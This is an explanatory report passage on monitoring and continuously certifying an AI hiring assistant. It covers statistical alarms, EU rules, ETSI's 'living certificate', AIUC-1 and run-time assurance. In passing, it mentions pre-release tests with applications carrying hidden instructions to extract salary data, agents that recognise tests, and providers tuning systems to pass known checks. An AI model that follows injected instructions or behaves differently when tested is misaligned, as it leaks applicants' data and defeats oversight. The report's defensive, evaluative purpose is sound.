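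More reviewers would shorten the wait. If employers use the assistant for 10,000 applications a week, a two-point rise means 200 extra wrong decisions each week, or about 3,300 by the time 50 reviews a week have produced the 820 labels the company needs. At ten minutes each, those 50 reviews take about eight hours a week. With 200 reviews a week, which is nearly a full-time job, the company would have its labels in about four weeks, after some 820 extra wrong decisions. The additional work seems worthwhile for a product that affects half a million applications a year, though a small company may disagree.

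Some measures need no labels and give much faster results. If half the applicants are women and the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates widens from 1.8 to 4.2 percentage points, about five days of data would give the company the same 80% chance of detecting the change. But the gap may have widened because the mix of applicants changed, whereas the March test compared equally qualified men and women. The company should treat the live figure as a reason to investigate and rerun the controlled test, not as proof that the assistant has become more biased.

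### Checking repeatedly without constant false alarms

The company won't want to wait 16 weeks before looking at its results. Suppose it runs a separate test each month instead, again with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Even if nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

Each month's test, with about 217 labels, would also have only a 40% chance of detecting a rise to 7%. Splitting a 5% error budget across the 12 tests, as a device maker can do with a series of updates, would reduce that chance to about 14%.

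Sequential tests avoid throwing away each month's evidence. One type keeps a running score that starts at 1 and changes after every labelled decision. The company multiplies the score by

- 0.07 / 0.05 = 1.4 if the decision was wrong, because errors are 1.4 times as likely at a 7% error rate as at 5%, or
- 0.93 / 0.95 ≈ 0.979 if it was right.

If the true error rate stays at 5%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the company checks. The company can therefore raise the alarm as soon as the score reaches 20. If the error rate is 7% from the start, reaching 20 takes a little over 800 decisions on average, about as many as the single test. If the rate is 15%, it takes fewer than 100, or about two weeks.

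This score is slow to detect a problem if the assistant starts well and gets worse later. During a good year, the score will typically fall below 0.001, and after a rise to 7% it would then usually take more than a year to reach 20. CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), a method from factory quality control, solves this by never letting the score fall below 1. The company then detects a rise to 7% after about 11 weeks on average, whenever the rise begins. CUSUM is the better choice for a service that runs indefinitely, although it has no lifetime limit on false alarms and the company can expect one roughly every two years.

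The calculation assumes that each reviewed decision is independent. If one employer's unusual vacancy produces 30 similar errors in a week, the score could rise sharply even though the assistant works normally elsewhere. A person should look at the errors behind an alarm before deciding that the whole system has deteriorated.

### Failures too rare for a sample

Sampling reveals much less about rare failures. If the true rate of serious failures is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible with 95% confidence:

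p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

At 50 reviews a week, the company checks 2,600 decisions a year. If it finds no serious failures, it can conclude only that the rate is probably below 3 / 2,600, or about 0.12%. Across 520,000 applications, that would allow up to 600 serious failures a year. If reviewers notice only 70% of the serious failures they review, the limit rises to about 860.

For rare harms, it makes more sense to scan everything automatically and have people check the suspicious cases. Suppose the assistant sends 500,000 emails a year and one in 10,000 discloses something confidential. A program that catches 90% of these leaks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails would flag 45 of the 50 leaks and about 5,000 harmless emails. Fewer than one in 100 flagged emails would be a real leak, but a person would have to read only about 97 of them a week. That is manageable if the reader stays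 attentive when nearly every email is harmless.

Complaints can reveal harms that no program searches for. But few rejected applicants know how the assistant ranked them, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the rankings are fair. Surveys have their own bias. One participant in NIST's workshops expected people to ignore automated requests for feedback unless they were unhappy.

### When the employer has the data

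The hiring company provides the assistant, but employers hold much of the evidence about its performance, such as whom they interviewed, whom they hired and who left within a year. Under Article 72, deployers "may" provide data, and Article 26 requires them to monitor the system according to its instructions and, where relevant, inform the provider. When a provider can't monitor a system alone, the draft of EN 18286 required it to include monitoring requirements in the instructions for use if necessary to reduce risk, and to consider specifying the tools and skills needed. A contract that requires employers to return reviewed samples each month would be more dependable than instructions alone.

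Pooling also makes detection faster. An employer that reviews five decisions a week would need over three years to collect 820 labels, while ten such employers together would need about 16 weeks. But a fault that affects only one employer, perhaps because of what is in its personnel records, may not show up in the pooled average. The company should therefore look for large changes at each employer and small changes across all of them.

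The logs for one task may also be split between the language model's supplier, the hiring company and the employer's email service. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging as a barrier to monitoring, along with limited knowledge of what other companies' components do. A shared reference number for each task would let an investigator put the parts together, but all three organisations would have to agree to use it and to disclose the relevant entries.

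Privacy law limits the sharing of monitoring data. Detailed logs of a job search could identify an applicant without a name, because the time, vacancy and sequence of events may be enough. One paper in NIST's review describes this as a trade-off between privacy and "granularity", or detail. The hiring company could keep full records briefly for investigations and only totals after that, provided it meets the six-month minimum for keeping logs.

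Testing for bias can require sensitive data. EU law gives special protection to data on ethnicity, religion and health, though not on sex or age. Article 4a, which the Digital Omnibus added to the AI Act, allows providers to process specially protected data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not be good enough. They must not share the data with other parties, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Deployers may do the same under similar conditions.

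This makes it difficult for employers to send applicants' ethnicity to the hiring company. It would be safer for each employer to run the test on its own data and send back only the totals. Even totals can expose someone if a group has only one applicant, so small employers might have to combine several months of results, which slows detection again.

### Who stops the assistant?

An alarm is useful only if somebody has the authority to respond. "If anything is found, who can act on it?" asked one participant in NIST's workshops. The draft of EN 18286 told providers to define in advance, as applicable, what counts as a breach of their quality objectives. The hiring company's plan could include

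- a single event, such as a confidential detail in an email, after which an engineer immediately disables email,
- several complaints of the same kind in a month, which the head of product has to investigate within a week,
- a CUSUM score of 20, after which reviewers examine the errors and decide whether to restore the previous version, and
- a gap of more than three points in a repeat of the controlled bias test, after which the company withdraws that version.

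Warnings should come before the legal or contractual limit is reached, because the company needs time to confirm and fix a fault. The employer also needs its own way to stop the assistant, since the provider may be unavailable at night or on weekends. Under Article 26, the employer must suspend use if it has reason to think that using the assistant as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at more risk than is reasonable and acceptable.

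Stopping everything may also cause harm, for example if applicants miss interviews that the assistant would have booked. The company could instead disable email and automatic rejections but let recruiters read applications in the order they arrived. This fallback needs testing too, and someone has to be available to do the work.

Restoring the March version isn't always enough. If the assistant made misleading notes in June, the March version will read them, so the company also needs an earlier copy of the memory. If the supplier has withdrawn the language model that the March version used, the company can't restore that version. The company must also keep the faulty version. Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities after a serious incident before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes.

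Fast detection matters more with agents because they can complete many steps before a person reads the first alert, and some of those steps can't be undone. The recipient of a leaked medical detail still knows it after the employer apologises. A hiring company can stop its own assistant, but it can't stop an applicant's personal agent that has already passed a message on.

For such actions, checking beforehand is more useful than detecting a fault quickly afterwards. The assistant could hold rejection emails for 24 hours, which few applicants would notice, and ask a recruiter before sending anything based on a personnel file. The delay helps only with faults detected within a day. If a small increase in wrong rejections takes 11 weeks to detect, nearly all the emails will have gone out by then.

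### What testing before release still does better

Before release, the company can test the assistant without a mistake losing anyone an interview. It can let the assistant try to delete records in a copy of an employer's database, or send it applications with hidden instructions designed to extract salary data. Waiting for these things to happen to a customer would be irresponsible, and monitoring might not catch the first attempt.

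Testing can also be much faster than monitoring. If recruiters have already labelled 820 applications, the company could run a new version on all of them in an afternoon instead of collecting labels for 16 weeks. Both versions can rank the same people, so a difference between their results doesn't come from a change in who applied. The company can also change only the name on a CV and see whether the rank changes, which monitoring can rarely show because few real applications differ only in the name.

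Testers can't reproduce everything that employers and applicants will do. Rao and colleagues note that laboratory tests leave out much of the variety of real use, so some later tests have to come from monitoring. For example, if a complaint reveals that the assistant misreads career breaks, the company can add 200 applications with career breaks to the test set that every quarterly release must pass.

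## Can certification itself be made continuous?

Certification can be made partly continuous. Software can keep testing a few measurable requirements and suspend a certificate when the system fails one. Engineers can also certify limits that hold however the adaptive part behaves. People still have to decide which requirements and limits to use. Most schemes for AI are very new, so there is little evidence of how well they work.

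Monitoring lets the provider find out if the hiring assistant has become biased. With a continuous certificate, employers would find out too, because the provider could no longer present the assistant as certified.

### Runtime certification

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International in California, argued in 2007 that engineers could leave some certification checks until a system's parts come together, or until it is running. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, builds on the assurance case, which is like the safety case for automated vehicles but can also cover other properties, such as security. Most claims in it depend on assumptions, so they have the form

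A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R,

which means that if the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ are true, the system S provably meets the requirement R. Engineers work out the argument before release. A monitor, which is a program that watches the system, then checks the assumptions during use.

For the hiring assistant, R might be that no rejection goes out without a recruiter's decision. One assumption is that the employer's login system can distinguish recruiters from other staff. If an office starts sharing one password, the claim is no longer supported, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

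Monitors can't check every assumption. In 2005, a navigation unit on a Boeing 777 near Perth restarted with two faulty accelerometers, although its software assumed that at most one could be faulty. The autopilot then responded to nearly random data. To check that assumption, a monitor would have had to identify the faulty sensors, which Rushby points out is often impossible.

Monitors also can't guarantee that something good will eventually happen, only that something bad doesn't. If the company promises that the assistant will eventually answer every applicant, no monitor can catch a breach, because the answer might still come. With a 14-day deadline, a monitor can raise the alarm on day 15.

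Rushby meant these checks mainly for circumstances nobody had anticipated, such as major damage to an aircraft in flight. He didn't want them to replace assessment before release.

### Conditional certificates and dynamic safety cases

Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp, then at the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, developed conditional safety certificates for machines that first connect to each other during use, such as a tractor and a baler from different makers. Each machine carries a digital certificate that lists its guarantees and the conditions for each. When the machines connect, software compares what one requires with what the other guarantees and selects the strongest guarantee whose conditions hold. Engineers assess all the guarantees beforehand, so only the matching happens at runtime.

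The hiring assistant could carry a certificate like this for its connection to an employer's email service:

- If the service guarantees to hold each message until a recruiter approves it, the assistant may write freely to applicants.
- If the service guarantees only to restrict the addresses, the assistant may send fixed invitations to interviews.
- Otherwise, the assistant may only prepare drafts.

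In the hospital where an update changed the meaning of a risk score, a conditional certificate could have automatically returned the ward monitor to its strict setting. However, both products would need a shared vocabulary for their guarantees, and agreeing on one is much easier for a tractor's speed than for the fairness of a ranking.

In a dynamic safety case, engineers can revise the safety argument itself. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed the idea in 2015 as a cycle in which engineers identify the uncertain steps in their argument, monitor data on them, analyse whether the data change their confidence, and respond by altering the system or the argument.

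Suppose the hiring company argues that poor rankings do little harm because recruiters read every application and correct mistakes. Data from employers then show that recruiters spend eight seconds on each applicant and almost never change the order. The assistant may still pass all its tests, but the company can no longer rely on recruiters as a safeguard. A conditional certificate would not detect this unless reading time was already one of its conditions. Revising the argument takes human judgement, so it will usually be slower than matching conditions.

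### Four schemes compared

Cloud computing had the same problem before AI did, because providers constantly change their services between annual audits. In the late 2010s, the EU-funded project EU-SEC developed continuous certification for cloud services. In January 2026, the European standards body ETSI published a specification for AI, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems*. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* reviews AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, from a buyer's point of view. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a machine-readable digital licence.

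| Scheme | What it measures | How often, and by whom | What suspends the certificate | Tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU-SEC | Technical properties, such as encryption and availability | At set intervals, by software whose set-up an auditor has checked | A missed target or a missing report | In a pilot |
| ETSI's specification | Metrics that the provider derives from laws, standards and policies | At every deployment of a new model and at intervals the provider sets, by the provider's software | A result outside the limits | The worked examples use invented companies |
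| AIUC-1 | Over 50 controls, and the agent's response to attacks | An audit each year by an accredited firm, and tests each quarter by the standard's owner | Missing the quarterly tests | In commercial use |
| Saparning's licence | Five scores from 0 to 100 | Not specified | An incident, false evidence, a change outside the approved scope or a stricter limit | No |

The cloud scheme had the easiest task because a stored file is either encrypted or not. The other three schemes deal with properties such as bias and harmful output, which people first have to define.

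### ETSI's "living certificate"

Under the ETSI specification, the provider collects the requirements that apply to an AI system and gives each a metric, a limit and a measurement frequency. Stakeholders approve this plan at the start, and again only after significant changes. Software takes the measurements, compares them with the limits and reports whether the system conforms. Events such as strong drift can also trigger a new assessment.

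The provider can assess itself, make the results available to an outside assessor, or apply for a certificate. A certification body could connect its computers to the provider's and automatically renew or revoke what ETSI calls a "living certificate". The provider is liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body for applying the rules correctly.

A provider's software can also query a supplier's assessment results. If the supplier of the hiring company's language model publishes such results, the company could learn that the model no longer conforms.

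Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* describes ETSI's specification as the first of its kind. The specification isn't a harmonised standard, so following it gives no presumption of conformity. ETSI acknowledges that the Act doesn't require continuous assessment, but expects future harmonised standards to require it.

One of ETSI's two examples is a fictional company's assistant that drafts replies to customers. Every week and at each deployment, a program scans the assistant's output and logs for personal data. The result is 0.3%, which is below the limit of 0.5%, so the assistant conforms. The company set the limit above zero partly because its scanner raises false alarms.

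That limit would be much too loose for the hiring assistant. If 0.3% of its 500,000 emails a year disclosed something confidential, that would be 1,500 leaks. The percentage also includes false alarms, so nobody can tell from it how many flagged messages were real leaks. A better approach would be to have a person check the flagged messages and to set the limit on confirmed leaks.

In the other example, a program checks a sales forecaster for drift every day, using the population stability index:

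PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where qᵢ is the share of the training data in group i and pᵢ is its share of current data. If the share of foreign applicants to an employer rose from 10% to 25%, the index would be

0.15 × ln(0.25 / 0.10) − 0.15 × ln(0.75 / 0.90) ≈ 0.16,

which is within the example's limit of 0.20. The forecaster scores 0.27, so its status becomes "non-conformant (temporary)" and the company has eight days to retrain it. Nothing in the example stops customers from using the forecasts in the meantime. That is reasonable for stock in a warehouse, but in eight days the hiring assistant would rank over 11,000 applications.

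### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. Unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, AIUC-1 certification includes attacks on the product itself. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* counts over 5,000 test scenarios, and Sensiba, an accredited auditor, reports that auditors must also review production code, configuration and logs. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, whose publisher has a certified agent, a certificate lasts 12 months and depends on quarterly tests.

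AIUC also updates the standard every quarter. A single company can move faster than the committee behind EN 18286, but two certificates issued nine months apart may then cover different requirements.

Companies are adopting AIUC-1. BlackLine, which sells accounting software, announced its certificate in November 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). A month earlier the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, had partnered with AIUC to offer an assurance certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Both announcements show demand for such certificates, but neither is evidence that certified agents do less harm.

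Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC has so many roles. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's staff also help clients find and close gaps before the audit, which certification bodies for ISO/IEC 42001 are not allowed to do.

AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance if certified agents failed. Most certification bodies have no such incentive to certify carefully, but it is weaker if, as Mindgard reports, AIUC earns commission and doesn't carry the full underwriting risk. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it also has a commercial interest.

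The vendor also decides which agent to certify and with which tools, since AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". If the hiring company added web search a week after a quarterly test, the new tool could go without an outside test for about 12 weeks. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which tools and model versions the audit covered and to request the latest retest results.

### A licence that computers can read

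Saparning proposes licensing each deployment separately, for one purpose in one country. The licence would cover the model, its data, the actions it may take, the people who supervise it and the means of stopping it. Assessors would score the deployment on risk, alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties, control and auditability. Every score would have to reach the regulator's minimum, so good control could not make up for poor auditability. In safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's confidence interval would also have to reach that minimum.

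An approved deployment would get a digitally signed certificate, which a hospital's or insurer's computer could check before letting the system run. Regulators could revoke the certificate at any time, and insurers could refuse to cover systems without one.

The separate limits are a good idea, but the proposal needs more work. It defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, which suggests that higher scores are worse, yet it approves only deployments that score above the limit. Presumably a higher score is meant to indicate lower risk. The proposal also provides for revocation when a system drifts out of compliance, but it doesn't specify how often to test for drift.

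The certificate's protection against fraud is weaker than Saparning suggests. It would contain a hash of the evidence, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. The hash would expose later tampering, but not an audit report that was false from the start, because that report would still match its hash.

### Certifying a limit instead of the behaviour

Aviation engineers have another approach, called run-time assurance. The ASTM International standard F3269 describes how to use it for aircraft functions too complex to certify by ordinary methods. The complex function flies the aircraft while a simpler monitor watches it. If the aircraft approaches a limit, a switch hands control to a simple backup. Engineers concentrate their most rigorous checks on the monitor, the switch and the backup.

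Suppose an adaptive program flies a drone at up to 20 metres per second, and the drone must not leave a test area. The monitor and switch need half a second to react, and the backup slows the drone by 4 metres per second every second. The drone therefore needs

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 4) = 60 metres

to stop, and the monitor has to act at least that far from the edge. An assessor can check the speed, the reaction time and the brakes without predicting where the adaptive program will steer.

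The US Air Force has used a related system on its F-16 fighters since 2014. It takes control of the aircraft when it is about to hit the ground, and has saved several pilots. It works on the same principle, except that the unpredictable part is the human pilot.

The hiring assistant's software can block a forbidden email before it is sent, so it needs no stopping distance. As a simple backup for the assistant's ranking, recruiters can read applications in the order they arrive. But it is hard to know when to switch to the backup, because an unfair ranking has no visible boundary like the edge of a test area.

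A badly designed response can also make matters worse. In 1997, the display system on American Airlines Flight 903 registered a roll of more than 40 degrees a second, treated the reading as implausible and reset itself. The reading was correct, and the pilots lost their instruments while trying to recover control. Assessors should therefore test the backup in the emergencies likely to trigger it.

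### One requirement for the hiring assistant

A continuous certificate for the hiring assistant could include the following requirement.

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Requirement | An applicant's apparent sex must not noticeably change the chance of making the shortlist |
| Metric | The gap in shortlisting rates between two versions of 16,000 recent applications, identical except for the name and other signs of sex |
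| Limit | The whole 95% confidence interval must lie within one percentage point of zero |
| Frequency | Every two weeks, and before a new ranking component or language model goes into use |
| Suspension rule | The assistant stops ranking, and the certificate shows as suspended, if a result is outside the limit or no valid result arrives for 21 days |

The limit is stricter than the company's usual three points because both versions of each application have the same qualifications, so a large gap has no innocent explanation. Without the rule about missing results, the company could avoid suspension by not running the test.

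If b applications make the shortlist only with a man's name and c only with a woman's, out of n in total, then

gap = (b − c) / n, with standard error √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

Suppose that in March b is 192 and c is 128. The gap is 0.4 points, with an interval from about 0.2 to 0.6, so the assistant passes. In May the supplier replaces the language model without notice, and in the next test b is 104 and c is 376. The gap is now 1.7 points in women's favour, with an interval from about 1.4 to 2.0. The assistant stops ranking until the certification body has reviewed the cause and the assistant has passed a new test.

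This test needs no human labels, and employers receive enough applications in two weeks to run it. The large sample also makes needless suspensions rarer. If the true gap stayed at 0.4 points, a test on 4,000 applications would fail almost a quarter of the time, while a test on 16,000 would fail about once in 3,000 runs.

The test would still miss a ranking that penalised career breaks, because that penalty doesn't depend on the name, even though it harms more women than men. The certificate would need a separate requirement for that.

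### Do metrics replace judgement?

Rushby calls certification "ultimately a human judgement" that perhaps shouldn't become fully mechanical. In the hiring example, someone chose the one-point limit and decided to change names rather than career histories. A computer can then report "conformant" every two weeks for years without anyone reconsidering those choices.

Supporters can reply that the judgement still takes place, but earlier and more openly. Under the ETSI specification, the provider has to justify each limit by the system's intended use. That justification gives others much more to criticise than an auditor's private decision that a bias test looks adequate.

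The reply works only if the metrics are good. In *AI Certification*, Kuch and Kirmes of Germany's accreditation body consider the procedures for certifying AI largely in place, but the tools for testing it are still in development. Providers may also tune their systems to pass a known test. Saparning hopes to prevent this by using five scores instead of one, but a provider can also tune its system to five known tests. Tests that change regularly, as AIUC's do, are harder to prepare for.

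It makes sense to automate suspension but not renewal. A failed test is good reason to stop and investigate, but a pass is little evidence about harms the test doesn't cover. People should therefore review the whole plan before they renew a certificate, even if every result was within its limit.

### Can anyone trust the provider's evidence?

In all three forms of ETSI's process, the provider designs the measurements and runs the software that takes them. An outside assessor works from the results, so more frequent reporting does not remove the weakness that let PIP deceive its auditors.

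Technology can solve part of this problem. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, introduced TRACE, a standard for evidence about AI agents as they run (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*). It relies on hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a record of the running software. This could show that employers are using the version that passed the bias test, but not that the test was good.

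The certification body could also open an ordinary employer account and submit test applications, without telling the company which vacancies are fake. This would be a cheap equivalent of the unannounced checks in Gujarat, but it would work less well on an agent that can recognise a test.

### Small providers

To use the ETSI method, a company first needs infrastructure for continuous monitoring, staff who can turn legal requirements into metrics, and an AI literacy programme. If these cost €100,000 a year, the hiring company would spend 0.5% of its €20 million turnover on them, while a rival with a turnover of €1 million would spend 10%. The bias test alone would require scoring 16,000 extra applications for every 20,000 real ones.

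Automation makes each further test cheaper, which helps companies that release often. ETSI also expects companies to reuse much of one system's plan for similar systems, but that doesn't help a small firm with a single product. Such a firm would benefit more from a shared testing service, run by a certification body or public institute, that applied the same bias test to every vendor's hiring tool.

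Whoever controls the certificates may also become hard to replace. Saparning lists "regulatory lock-in" and "economic rents" among the strategic advantages of deployment licences. These advantages would go to the organisation that issues the licences, at its customers' expense.

### Rights that have no metric

ETSI assumes that people can turn standards, laws and ethical guidelines into measurable tests for any type of AI system. It also wants every source of requirements to supply metrics, or at least let someone derive them. The assessment could therefore leave out a right that nobody can measure. It could also leave out a risk that the provider has accepted, since accepted risks are "not part of the assessment".

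When rejected applicants challenge a decision, the company could measure the share of complaints it answers within 30 days, and it could reach 100% by sending everyone the same letter. Whether an applicant got a fair hearing depends on what the letter said and whether anyone reconsidered the application.

This is a good argument against relying on metrics alone, but a weak one against using them at all. Discrimination is a fundamental rights issue, and the test with changed names can detect one form of it within two weeks. To look for problems that the metrics miss, people outside the company could read a sample of complaints each year. ETSI's definition of stakeholders includes people a system affects, so a provider could ask job applicants to help review the plan, although the specification leaves the provider to decide which stakeholders are relevant. The certificate should also list the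 rights that nobody has measured, so that an employer doesn't mistake passing results for a complete assessment.
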